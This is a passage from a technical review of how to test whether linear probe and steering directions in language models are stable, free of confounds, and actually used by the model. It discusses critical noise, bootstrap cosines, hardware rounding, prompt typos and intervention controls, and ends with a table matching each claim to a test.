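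Dividing by the RMS is also an imperfect correction, because a few coordinates with very large values can dominate the RMS without helping to separate the classes. Retraining on rescaled activations with the same learning rate and number of passes can also change the direction, so the normalised test may compare different probes. A simpler alternative is s from the AUROC formula, which is the gap between the classes' average scores, measured in within-class standard deviations. It stays the same if one rescales the activations and adjusts the weights to match, it keeps growing after accuracy has levelled off, and it requires no noise.

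### Three fine-tuning corpora

The same study compared three copies of OLMo-2 1B fine-tuned on different texts. Each copy started from the checkpoint at step 1,000 and was fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and freezes the original weights. One copy learned from fables and fairy tales, one from repeated declarations such as "Stealing is wrong", and one from texts by Darwin.

The best probe accuracy over the 16 layers was 0.740 for the stories and 0.750 for both Darwin and the declarations. Average critical noise, measured on a coarse grid that ended at 10, was 7.38 for the stories, 6.94 for Darwin and 5.63 for the declarations. The study concluded that the declarations had made the moral representation more fragile without affecting probe accuracy.

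The evidence for equal accuracy is weak. With 96 test examples, 0.740 and 0.750 differ by a single example, and each has a standard error of about 0.04. These accuracies are from the best layer, whereas critical noise is averaged over all layers. If the declarations had lowered accuracy in the weaker layers, average critical noise could have fallen for that reason alone. Comparing accuracy averaged over layers would show whether critical noise adds information beyond accuracy.

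A later analysis calculated the critical noise from the distribution of margins instead of using a grid and simulated noise. Declarations again had the lowest value, at 2.90, compared with 4.11 and 4.63 for the other corpora. After normalisation, the values were 1.37, 1.75 and 1.87. The difference between stories and declarations was 1.34 in raw units (95 per cent interval 0.24 to 2.47) and 0.44 after normalisation (0.01 to 0.91).

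The study's estimate that scale accounts for about two thirds of the raw difference relies on comparing 1.34 with 0.44, which are in different units. The activations had an average RMS of 2.2 to 2.5, so dividing by the RMS would shrink any difference by more than half, even if all three models had the same scale. Percentages avoid this problem: critical noise for the declarations was 29 and 37 per cent below that for the other two corpora before normalisation, and 22 and 27 per cent below afterwards. Scale therefore explains only about a quarter of the gap.

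The remaining effect is uncertain because the normalised interval barely excludes zero. The interval also leaves out variation between fine-tuning runs, since there is only one fine-tuned model per corpus.

### Dense and mixture-of-experts models

In the study of six moral foundations, Reblitz-Richardson compared OLMo-2 1B with OLMoE-1B-7B, a mixture-of-experts model in which each token uses 8 of 64 parallel subnetworks at every layer. The average critical noise was about 2.3 times as high in OLMo-2 (5.0) as in OLMoE (2.2). Scaling the noise to each layer's RMS reduced the ratio to about 1.2, with averages of 10.0 and 8.2. OLMoE's smaller activations therefore appear to explain most of the raw difference.

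The OLMo-2 average of exactly 10.0 equals the highest level on the standard grid. If the normalised test used that grid, every OLMo-2 value was at the maximum, and the true gap could be larger than 1.2.

An earlier comparison that used one probe for all moral content found a raw gap of 4.2. Reblitz-Richardson attributes the difference between 4.2 and 2.3 to training data, because that probe was trained on 192 pairs and each foundation's probe on only 32. This could happen because, as the running example shows, more data increases critical noise for any probe whose direction is still inaccurate, and the increase may differ between the two models.

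Within each model, the foundations were too close to rank. In OLMo-2, the interval was 3.6 to 8.6 for sanctity and 3.5 to 8.0 for care. These intervals cover only the variation between random noise draws. With 16 test examples, accuracy near 0.6 has a standard error of about 0.12 for a single draw, and averaging ten draws reduces it to 0.04. Using the formula for accuracy under noise would remove this error, but not the uncertainty from having only 16 test examples.

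### Margin, redundancy and missing coordinates

*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* interprets critical noise as a measure of both redundancy and margin, on the grounds that a feature encoded in many directions can survive noise that would destroy any one of them. However, the formula contains only margins. Redundancy can increase critical noise by increasing the margin, but a redundant representation and a concentrated one with the same margins have the same critical noise.

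In the running example, a probe along the true direction has a critical noise of 15.8 whether the class difference of length 8 lies entirely in one coordinate or the activations are rotated so that it is spread equally over all 2,048. This is because the noise is equally strong in every direction.

Removing a random half of the coordinates does distinguish the two cases. If the difference between the class means is spread evenly across the coordinates, the means are still √32 ≈ 5.7 apart in each half, and the best probe is still 99.8 per cent accurate. If the difference lies in one coordinate, the probe performs at chance whenever that coordinate is removed, which happens half the time, and otherwise loses no accuracy.

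Raju (2026), in *Geometric Stability*, measures redundancy without labels by randomly splitting the coordinates into two halves and computing the cosine distance between every pair of examples using each half separately. The score is the Spearman correlation between the two lists of distances, averaged over 30 splits. A score of 1 means both halves rank the distances identically.

Raju tested whether this score predicts how much probes depend on which coordinates are available. The study trained logistic regression probes on 100 random halves of the coordinates for each of 170 vision models and six image datasets, and measured dependence as the standard deviation of test accuracy across the halves. The correlation between the score and this standard deviation ranged from −0.69 for satellite images to +0.38 for photographs of flowers. After controlling for LogME, an estimate of how well a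 linear model can predict the labels from the full representation, the correlation was between −0.32 and −0.51 for five datasets and not significant for flowers. LogME was the stronger predictor, with correlations from −0.51 to −0.94 after controlling for the score.

Probe accuracy can be stable between halves even when distances are not, as the DINOv2 family shows. Of the 36 model families, DINOv2 had the least consistent distances between halves on the flower dataset, with a score of 0.32. But its probe accuracy also varied least between halves, with a standard deviation of 0.0005. Nearly every half could contain the information needed to classify flowers even though the other structure was missing.

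The score depends on the choice of coordinates. Raju rotated a representation to its principal axes, which left all distances between the full activations unchanged but lowered the score from 0.90 to near zero. The test is therefore suitable for questions about pruning or selecting coordinates, but not for questions about directions in general. The score also did not predict robustness to corrupted images. Its correlation with the loss of performance was −0.03 on one dataset and +0.26 on another, whereas a protective effect would have produced a negative correlation.

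For a probe direction, one could train separate probes on two complementary halves of the coordinates and correlate their scores on new examples. The cosine between the two weight vectors would be meaningless because they apply to different coordinates. In the evenly spread version of the running example, the scores of the best probes on the two halves correlate at 0.89 overall but at zero within each class, because both halves identify the class but their errors are independent.

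### Noise on training activations

Adding noise before the fit tests the direction itself. For the mean difference, noise with standard deviation τ adds dτ² to the total variance of each activation, so the sampling error becomes

T = 2 (tr(Σ) + dτ²)/n.

In the running example, τ = 1 doubles T to 256 and, at 32 examples per class, lowers the cosine with the true direction from 0.58 to 0.45. The noise is equally strong in every direction, so it makes the estimate less precise without changing the direction being estimated.

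With real activations, researchers can compare the noisy fit with the clean one. Let R = 2dτ²/n be the part of the error that the added noise contributes, and let T again be the error without it. The expected cosine between the two fits is about

√((S + T) / (S + T + R)).

| Noise τ | Cosine with the clean fit | Cosine if the labels are random |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.997 | 0.995 |
| 0.5 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
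| 1.0 | 0.77 | 0.71 |

With little noise, even a direction fitted to random labels looks almost perfectly stable, because the two fits being compared use the same training examples and share their sampling error. The test therefore needs a shuffled-label baseline at every noise level. At τ = 1, the test gives the same values as the bootstrap because the added noise is as large as the natural variation between examples.

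Noise has a further effect on probes fitted by least squares. Let εᵢ be the noise added to training activation i. The squared error for that example is

(yᵢ − w·xᵢ − b − w·εᵢ)².

Averaged over the noise, the cross term disappears because εᵢ has mean zero, and the average of (w·εᵢ)² is τ²‖w‖². The expected loss over N examples is therefore

Σᵢ (yᵢ − w·xᵢ − b)² + Nτ²‖w‖²,

which is a ridge penalty. Researchers usually credit this equivalence to Bishop (1995). In the earlier formula for the ridge direction, (Σ_w + λI)⁻¹θ, the noise adds τ² to the variance in every direction, so λ = τ².

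The equivalence holds for the average over many noise draws, for example when training uses fresh noise on every pass. A fit to one noisy copy of the data also contains random error from that draw, so its cosine with the clean fit reflects both this error and the penalty's systematic pull towards the mean difference. Comparing several noisy fits with one another would isolate the random error, and their average could then be compared with the clean fit to estimate the systematic pull. In the earlier two-coordinate example, noise with τ = 1 moves the least-squares direction from (1, −1) to (2, −1). That shift comes from the penalty and does not show that the original direction was unstable.

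For logistic regression, small noise adds approximately

½τ²‖w‖² Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability that the probe assigns to the positive class. The penalty is weak for examples that the probe classifies confidently. But normal noise has no upper limit, so some noisy copies always fall on the wrong side of the boundary. The average loss then has a unique minimum even when the clean examples are separable, which removes the ambiguity that makes few-shot logistic directions depend on the optimiser.

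### Rounding errors in the hardware

Computers round after each addition, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of its terms. Many GPU programs change that order with the batch size, the number of texts processed together. Number formats with fewer digits produce larger errors. A deployed probe may therefore receive slightly different activations than it would have during training, even for the same text.

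*Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) measured the effects of batch size (4, 8 or 16 texts) and number format (three formats) in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B. The study trained 768 linear and nonlinear probes to classify the sentiment of film reviews or detect spam, then froze them and tested them under other settings. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, changing only the batch size altered the activations in the two larger models by about 1 per cent of their length. In float16, which stores three more bits of precision, the change was about one-eighth as large.

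The next table compares the verdicts of the same probes in two runs with different settings.

| Token that the probe reads | Verdicts changed, all examples | Same generated text | Different generated text | Change in accuracy, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | 0.08% | 0.07% | 0.11% | 0.04 |
| 5th generated token | 0.87% | 0.12% | 3.75% | 0.18 |
| 10th generated token | 1.64% | 0.13% | 7.48% | 0.23 |
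| 20th generated token | 2.76% | 0.15% | 12.87% | 0.31 |

Rounding changed fewer than one verdict in a thousand on the prompt, which the margin formula helps explain. A change of 1 per cent of an activation's length, spread evenly over all directions, corresponds to τ of about 0.01 in RMS units. In the running example with 32 training examples per class, that would change about 0.02 per cent of verdicts, almost all for examples very close to the boundary. However, Khatri found that real rounding errors tend to be larger in directions where the activations vary more.

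The larger changes came from the text that the models generated. When two words are almost equally likely, a rounding error can change which one the model generates, and everything after it may differ. With bfloat16, changing the batch size altered the first generated token for 2.1 per cent of examples, and by the 20th token a quarter of the examples had different tokens, so the probes were applied to different text. With the more precise float32 format, changing the batch size altered none of the tokens compared and none of the 201,960 verdicts.

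Most of this does not show up in accuracy because the changes cancel out. At the 20th token, 6,671 verdicts switched in one direction and 6,813 in the other. The share of changed verdicts is more informative than accuracy for a monitor that acts on individual conversations.

Refitting would reveal little instability at this noise level. With τ = 0.01 in the running example, noise adds only 0.013 to a sampling error T of 128. The tests also covered two fairly easy tasks and used much smaller batches than many commercial systems do. A probe for a harder concept, with more examples near its boundary, could change its classifications more often.

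### Typing errors in the prompt

Errors in the text can change an activation in ways that random noise does not. They can also change the correct label when the probe predicts whether the model's own answer is right, because a typing error may change that answer.

In *Unsure but Certain*, Yadav, Patro and Agneeswaran (2027) trained such a probe on LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model that fills in the tokens of a fully masked answer over several steps. The questions were school mathematics problems, and the training set included clean prompts and prompts with swapped letters. They trained the probe on activations averaged over the answer's tokens, then froze it and tested it on other kinds of error, other error rates and another task. The table compares the probe's AUROC with that of the model's own confidence.

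| Test condition | Model's confidence | Frozen probe |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped letters, as in training | 0.575 | 0.720 |
| Wrong neighbouring key | 0.613 | 0.740 |
| Inserted letters | 0.652 | 0.759 |
| Deleted words | 0.589 | 0.624 |
| Swapped letters, one third of the training rate | 0.627 | 0.766 |
| Swapped letters, twice the training rate | 0.671 | 0.740 |
| Science questions with swapped letters | 0.483 | 0.503 |

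The probe kept its advantage for wrong keys, inserted letters and other error rates. Its gains for deleted words and science questions were not statistically significant. The test with deleted words had only 200 examples, which could have been too few to detect a modest gain. A probe refitted to the science questions gained 0.105, so the activations contained useful information that the original direction did not capture.

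Yadav and colleagues conclude that the correctness direction does not change with the type or severity of the noise. Their results support the narrower claim that one direction remains useful across these conditions. This does not show that the direction is unchanged, because Checkervarty's nearly perpendicular directions also classified one another's examples well. To show that the direction itself stays the same, one would have to refit the probe for each type of error and compare the cosines between the resulting directions with split-half cosines from a single type.

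AUROC can also stay the same when the scores change. If typing errors lowered every score by the same amount, the ranking and therefore the AUROC would be unchanged, but a fixed threshold would reject many correct answers. Typing errors clearly affect the activations, because another probe on the same model distinguished clean from corrupted prompts with an AUROC of 0.986.

In a further experiment, Yadav and colleagues replaced words with real human misspellings. The probe's AUROC was 0.781, compared with 0.633 for the model's confidence. But they refitted the probe for this test, so the result shows that the information survives human misspellings, but not whether the original direction does. The model also answered 76.5 per cent of the misspelled problems correctly, compared with 56.0 per cent reported for clean prompts in the main experiment. Misspellings are unlikely to make the model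 more accurate at mathematics, so the two experiments probably differed in other settings too.

Yadav and colleagues repeated the main experiment with new random letter swaps, refitting the probe each time. Over four runs, the average gain on the mathematics problems was 0.073, with a standard deviation of 0.076. The probe did worse than the model's confidence in one run, where cross-validation had chosen a ridge penalty about thirty times weaker than in the others and used only the last token's activation. They attribute the failure to that choice because the letter swaps in this run were not unusually harmful.

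## What a stable direction shows about a representation

Suppose a deception probe has passed the tests described so far. Separate halves of the data give similar directions, and the bootstrap cosine is well above its no-signal baseline. To conclude that the model represents deception along this direction and acts on it, a researcher needs five claims:

1. The direction is reproducible, so a new fit on similar data returns nearly the same vector.
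2. The labels determine the direction, and not the random seed, the penalty or the overall shape of the activations.
3. The direction tracks deception, and not something that happens to accompany deception in the training texts.
4. The model represents deception along this one direction.
5. The model uses the direction when it produces its output.

Each later claim can be false even if all the earlier ones are true. For example, the average of all training activations is reproducible but doesn't depend on the labels, which can be checked by shuffling them and seeing that the average stays the same. The last three claims need other evidence.

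### How a confound raises stability

Suppose the positive texts in the running example are also longer than the negative ones, and text length has its own axis in activation space, perpendicular to the concept axis. The class means are still 8 apart on the concept axis, but they are now also 16 apart on the length axis. The signal S rises from 64 to 64 + 256 = 320, while the sampling error T for 32 examples per class stays at 128.

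| Mean difference, 32 examples per class | No confound | Positive texts are longer |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine between two independent estimates | 0.33 | 0.71 |
| Bootstrap cosine | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Critical noise | 9 | 30 |
| Accuracy on new texts from the same source | 0.99 | above 0.9999 |
| Cosine with the concept's direction | 0.58 | 0.38 |
| Accuracy when length is unrelated to the label | 0.99 | 0.50 |

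The confound improves every measure in the first four rows, although it turns the direction away from the concept. In the last row, text lengths differ as much as before but no longer correlate with the label. The probe still classifies by length and is right only half the time. If length were the only difference between the classes, the direction would converge on the length axis and be perfectly reproducible.

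In 2017, Kia and colleagues made this distinction for brain decoding, separating reproducibility from representativeness. For directions of length one, it takes a simple form. Let ŵ be the direction fitted on a random training set, m the average of ŵ over all such training sets, and t the concept's true direction. Then

average cosine between ŵ and t = m·t = ‖m‖ cos(m, t).

The factor ‖m‖ measures reproducibility, since two independent fits have an expected cosine of ‖m‖². The factor cos(m, t) measures representativeness. In the example, the product of the two factors is 0.58 × 1 = 0.58 without the confound and 0.85 × 0.45 = 0.38 with it. More data moves ‖m‖ towards 1 but leaves cos(m, t) at 0.45 in the confounded case. Resampling can estimate only ‖m‖, because it does not use t.

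### The molecular study

In *Molecules Meet Language*, Elabid, Brzoza and colleagues (2026) trained a network to compress a molecule, written as a string of tokens in the SELFIES notation, into a code of 256 numbers and to rebuild the string from that code. They froze the network and fitted linear regressions to predict chemical properties from the codes. Larger molecules usually need longer strings, so a direction that predicts size may actually represent string length. The rank correlation between string length and the number of heavy atoms (all atoms except hydrogen) was 0.98.

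To control for this, they predicted each property from the string's length, its number of branch tokens, its number of ring tokens, and the variety of its tokens. They subtracted the prediction and fitted a new probe to the remainder. The table gives the share of variance that the probes explained on test molecules.

| Property | Original values | Remainder |
|---|---|---|
| Number of heavy atoms | 0.975 | 0.655 |
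| Molecular weight | 0.948 | 0.592 |
| Share of carbon atoms that are saturated | 0.895 | 0.831 |
| Polar surface area | 0.806 | 0.686 |
| Estimated ease of synthesis | 0.641 | 0.602 |

For nearly all properties, the median bootstrap cosine was close to 1 before and after the correction, far above 0.71, the baseline for least squares with this much data. The labels therefore clearly determine the directions. But the cosines do not show that the probe for molecular weight depended much more on string features than the probe for saturated carbon did. Elabid and colleagues warn that stability alone is not evidence that a direction is free of confounds. With 635,522 training molecules and only 256 dimensions, sampling error is tiny, so a refit will return nearly the same direction regardless of what that direction tracks.

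After the correction, the typical direction was still closer to the confound directions than random directions are, but the probe's scores may not follow string length. If length is an exact linear function of the code, a least-squares probe fitted to the remainder gives scores that are uncorrelated with length on the training data, whatever the ordinary cosine between the two weight vectors. Correlating the scores with each string feature on test molecules would show whether the scores follow those features.

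This kind of correction can also remove too much. Extra atoms make the string longer, so subtracting everything that length predicts removes some of the information about the molecule's size. A lower score on the remainder therefore does not prove that the original probe relied on a shortcut. The correction also cannot remove a confound that nobody measured.

### What the moral controls rule out

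In the moral-foundations study, the six directions have an average cosine of 0.26, compared with 0.013 for matched non-moral concepts (sentiment, register, grammaticality, tense, number and topic) and 0.53 for non-moral concepts that shared one set of neutral statements. Probes for all the matched concepts reached perfect peak accuracy, so failed probes do not explain their low cosines. These controls make it unlikely that just any six probes trained against matched neutral texts would have shown the same similarity as the moral ones.

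These results do not show that the common component is moral, because moral sentences are also emotionally charged, as Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges. An average cosine can reveal emotional charge only if several of the concepts share it, and sentiment was the only clearly emotional concept among the six. Testing for emotional charge would require a control set of several emotional but non-moral concepts, each with matched neutral texts. He mentions such a control but did not run it.

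His replication on the Moral Foundations Vignettes has a similar weakness. The six directions from the vignettes had average cosines of 0.42 to 0.62 with one another, depending on the layer, and he counts the positive values as a replication. But he computed all six against the same neutral texts, and non-moral concepts reached 0.53 under that design, though with a different estimator and a smaller model. The positive cosines are therefore weak evidence of a moral component.

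The choice of baseline matters just as much for the moral dilemmas. Reblitz-Richardson measured how much of each dilemma's direction lies in the plane of the two foundations it sets against each other. At each dilemma's best layer, the average share of squared length in that plane was 0.118. This is 2.7 times the share in planes of two foundations that the dilemma does not involve, which is 0.044 because all the moral directions are similar. A random vector would have a share of only 0.001, so using it as the baseline would exaggerate the result. On average, about 88 per cent of the squared length lies outside the plane of the dilemma's own foundations.

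### Changing the prompt or the dataset

Resampling keeps the prompt template fixed, and a new template can change the direction far more than new examples do. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* compared seven templates on the 36 behaviour datasets. The templates differed in whether they included the answer, an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and five worked examples. Vectors for the same behaviour from different templates had cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86, with higher values for closely similar templates. Yet all seven types of vector shifted the model's answers towards the behaviour by similar amounts on average, and none was consistently best.

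Nearly perpendicular vectors can have equal effects because a small push changes the output only through its component along one direction, the gradient of the output. Suppose two vectors each have a cosine of 0.26 with the gradient and are otherwise unrelated. They have equal effects per unit of length, but their cosine with each other is only 0.26² ≈ 0.07. Similar steering results are therefore no evidence that two vectors have the same direction. The vectors were also not interchangeable. Datasets that were easy to steer with one template were usually easy to steer with the others, but the effects on individual questions correlated much less, and the correlation was negative for some pairs of templates.

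Ramaswamy et al. (2023) found that concept-based explanations of an image model can change considerably with the dataset used to probe it. But as with the moral vignettes, a low cosine between directions from two datasets is hard to interpret without split-half cosines for each dataset.

A probe's direction can also carry over to new texts when its threshold does not. Reblitz-Richardson applied probes trained on plain moral sentences to short narrative dilemmas. The authority and loyalty probes classified these dilemmas with close to chance accuracy. But when he compared each dilemma with its neutral twin, the moral text scored higher along the probe's direction in more than 90 per cent of pairs. The narrative style had shifted all the scores, and comparing twins cancels the shift. Researchers who test only the full classifier could wrongly conclude that the direction does not carry over.

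### Changing the definition

What a truth probe learns depends on which statements count as untrue. Most contrast sets contain only true and false statements, so they do not specify how a probe should treat a claim about a city that does not exist. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two-class probes often confidently label such claims true or false, and concludes that these probes track proxies that partly reflect truth. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) reports that truth directions are also sensitive to context, and discusses the worry that a probe may track what people commonly believe. Resampling could not reveal this problem if every popular belief in the contrast set were true.

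Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, deliberately changed the definition of "true" used to train a probe. They used 21 models and statements about cities, medical treatments and word meanings. Besides true and false statements, they included fictional ones, such as the location of Bikini Bottom, and statements about invented names that no model should have seen. They first trained a probe to separate true statements from all others, then moved one group of fictional or invented statements into the "true" class and retrained it. They counted the real true statements that the first probe accepted and the new one rejected. The median rate across models was below 2 per cent for cities, 4 per cent for medicine and 8 per cent for word meanings.

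These figures measure changed verdicts, and the direction may have moved much more than they suggest. Suppose the average activations of true, false and fictional statements form an equilateral triangle, with equal numbers of each. When only true statements count as true, the mean difference points from the midpoint of the false and fictional averages to the true average. When fictional statements also count as true, it points from the false average to the midpoint of the other two. These directions are 60 degrees apart, but both probes accept every true statement if the averages are far enough apart. The low rates are also unsurprising because real true statements stay in the "true" class throughout.

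In a second experiment, Dies and colleagues left the probe out and placed 100 fictional or invented statements in the prompt before asking whether a real statement was true. The models withdrew many of their correct judgements. For cities, the median withdrawal rates were 51 and 53 per cent with two kinds of invented statement, and 17 and 27 per cent with fictional ones. This experiment tests a different kind of stability, because a longer prompt changes the activations, while relabelling changes only the probe. A probe that is stable under relabelling could still fail on the activations that the new prompts produce.

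### Whether the concept lies along one direction

A reproducible direction may capture only a small part of what the model encodes. In the molecular study, a linear probe for the number of spiro atoms (atoms where two rings meet at a single point) explained 9 per cent of the variance, while a small neural network trained on the same codes explained 63 per cent. For bridgehead atoms, another feature of ring structure, the figures were 15 and 79 per cent. These linear directions can still be stable. If the codes varied equally in all directions, a probe that explained 9 per cent of the variance would have a bootstrap cosine of about 0.998 with this many molecules. The data would determine the probe's direction almost exactly, even though a linear probe misses most of the information.

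A linear probe can also be accurate when the concept needs several directions. Suppose half of the deceptive texts contain outright lies and the other half mislead by omission. Lies shift activations by 8 units along one axis, and omissions shift them by 8 units along another. Honest texts are centred at the origin, and the noise has variance one. A probe that uses the mean difference, which points halfway between the two axes, is about 99.8 per cent accurate. But this direction represents an average of the two kinds of deception, which no text in the set shows. Steering an honest text by the full mean difference moves its activation to (4, 4), which is 5.7 units from the centre of either kind.

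Removing the direction from the activations and training new probes would reveal this. After the removal, the two kinds of deceptive text would lie on opposite sides of the honest text. A linear probe could detect only one kind at a time, but a rule based on distance from the origin would still be more than 99 per cent accurate. Fitting a separate direction for each kind of text is another good test, if there are enough examples to measure the split-half cosine of each direction.

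The model's activations may also vary mainly with other properties. Reblitz-Richardson grouped the moral activations of OLMo-2 7B by similarity, without using the labels, and compared the groups with the six foundations. Agreement between the groups and the foundations peaked at 0.03, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. A probe can thus read out a distinction that explains little of how the activations differ overall.

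### Linear readout from random features

Even perfect linear readout does not show that the network learned the concept. Take two properties of a text, x₁ and x₂, each +1 or −1, and let the label say whether they match. No linear probe can separate the classes from x₁ and x₂ alone, because the matching cases lie at opposite corners of a square. Now add a layer with the units

max(0, x₁ + x₂) and max(0, −x₁ − x₂).

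Their sum is 2 when the properties match and 0 when they differ, so a linear probe on this layer is always right. The units don't need training for this, because in a wide layer with random weights, some combination of units is practically certain to give the same result. The probe direction would also be reproducible, because the random weights stay fixed while the researcher resamples the texts.

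The layer could still be said to represent the match, since the information is there in linear form, but this doesn't show that training gave the concept its own direction. The appropriate control is to fit the same probe to an untrained copy of the network. The moral probes pass this test, with an average accuracy of 0.51 before training and 0.96 to 0.98 later on. The control should be run with several training-set sizes, because a probe fitted to 64 examples may miss the right combination of random features even if it would find it with 64,000.

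### Whether the model uses the direction

Probing only observes activations, so a claim about use requires an intervention. For a direction u of length one, the two standard interventions replace an activation x as follows:

ablation: x′ = x − (u·x)u

steering: x′ = x + αu

Ablation removes the component along u and tests whether the output depends on it. Steering adds a step of size α along u and tests whether this is enough to change the output. A direction that detects a property well can still fail either test. For example, the general truth direction described earlier classified statements well in every domain, but the version used for steering made correct answers slightly less likely.

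In a similar case from the molecular study, Elabid and colleagues moved the codes of 50 molecules along each probe direction, decoded the results and recalculated the property from the new molecules. Six properties rose steadily, including polar surface area and the share of saturated carbon. Ease of synthesis did not, although its probe hardly depended on string features. Molecules far from the starting point became harder to make. The steps went up to 150 units in either direction, but the codes would have a typical length of only 16 if they followed the standard normal distribution that training pulls them towards. Smaller steps would therefore show more about how the directions affect ordinary molecules, though the real codes may be longer than 16 units.

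The effect of an intervention also depends on how accurate the direction is. In the running example, a direction from 32 examples per class has a cosine of 0.58 with the true one. Ablating it reduces the distance between the class means only from 8 to 6.5, and a new probe could still reach 99.9 per cent accuracy. If the model's behaviour did not change, that could be because most of the signal was still there. Poor stability therefore makes a negative ablation result hard to interpret.

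Positive results also need controls. Reblitz-Richardson reports that ablating a foundation's direction in OLMo-2 7B mainly affected the model's continuations of texts about that foundation, and that adding more of the direction had a larger effect. He calls these checks preliminary because they include no random directions for comparison, and the largest effects occurred at strengths that push activations outside their normal range.

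Having a larger effect than random directions is only a minimum standard. With d = 2,048, a random direction typically has a cosine of 0.022 with the gradient of the output. A direction with a cosine of 0.1 would have an effect more than four times as large, even though it is 84 degrees from the gradient. Comparison with directions for likely confounds and related concepts is a harder test. *Truth-value judgment in language models* describes earlier work that compared several truth directions in this way and found that the mean difference was the most effective at making a model call false statements true. This result is evidence for preferring one estimator over another, which stability could not provide.

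### Whether agreement predicts steering success

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* tested whether steering along the average activation difference of a contrast set works better when the individual differences point in similar directions. For each of its 36 datasets, it computed a steering vector from 250 pairs, measured the average cosine between the vector and the individual pair differences, and steered the model on 500 other questions. Datasets with higher average cosines had larger average effects and fewer questions on which steering had the opposite of the intended effect. The share of such questions ranged from 3 to 50 per cent across datasets. Steering also worked better on datasets whose classes were further apart along the steering direction, relative to their spread.

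The link with average effect may partly reflect the length of the steering vectors. When differences point in different directions, they partly cancel, so their average is shorter. A typical difference was about twice as long as the steering vector in the most steerable datasets and more than four times as long in the least steerable. Since the differences themselves were, if anything, longer in the steerable datasets, adding the same multiple of each vector would have given the most steerable datasets a push at least twice as large as the least steerable. The link with questions where steering had the opposite of its intended effect is more convincing, because a longer push in the same direction should not change the sign of a small effect.

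The relationship also disappears when one compares templates instead of datasets. When the prompt contained an instruction and no answer, vectors from only ten pairs had cosines above 0.9 with the full vector, but they steered no better than the others. This is probably because every positive prompt had an instruction to show the behaviour and every negative prompt had an instruction to avoid it. The difference between the instructions appears in every pair and raises agreement, whether or not the model uses it to choose an answer. The comparison is not entirely fair, since the test prompts resembled one of the templates without instructions, but it shows that a researcher cannot choose a template by agreement alone.

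These results are all correlations from one model. If the model represents a behaviour along a single direction, that could produce both consistent differences and successful steering, without either causing the other.

### What an unstable direction leaves open

An unstable probe direction does not show that the representation lacks the concept. In the running example, the concept has a definite direction, but independent estimates of it barely agree because eight examples per class are too few to estimate it reliably.

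Redundancy can make weight vectors unstable even with plenty of data. Suppose two coordinates contain almost identical copies of a concept. One fit may put all its weight on the first copy and another may put it all on the second. The cosine between the two weight vectors would then be zero, although the probes give almost the same scores and their Mahalanobis cosine is near 1. The mean difference would be stable because it includes both copies equally. A weight vector fit with a ridge penalty would also be stable.

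The concept may also have no linear direction. In the example of two matching properties, both classes have the same average activation at the input. The mean difference there is therefore only sampling error and changes with every sample, even though x₁ and x₂ completely determine the label. A nonlinear probe would easily learn the label from them. The ring features in the molecular study are a less extreme case. A nonlinear probe can memorise more than a linear one, so it should have a shuffled-label control and unseen test examples.

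### Which test each claim needs

| Claim | Test | Result that counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| The direction is reproducible | Fit it on samples that share no examples, topics or speakers | The fits have a low cosine |
| The labels determine it | Repeat the same fits with shuffled labels | Agreement is just as high |
| It tracks the intended concept | Test it on texts in which likely confounds vary independently of the label | The scores follow the confound |
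| It does not depend on the prompt, dataset or definition | Refit it under each and compare with split-half cosines | Agreement is clearly lower between versions than within each |
| The concept lies along one direction | Fit each kind of example separately, and train linear and nonlinear probes after removing the direction | The kinds have different directions, or the new probes still work |
| Training made the concept linearly readable | Fit the same probe to an untrained copy of the network | The untrained copy does as well |
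| The model uses the direction | Ablate it and steer along it, with confound and random directions as controls | The effects are no larger than those of the controls |
| The model does not encode the concept | Add examples and try nonlinear probes at every layer | Any probe beats its shuffled-label control on new examples |
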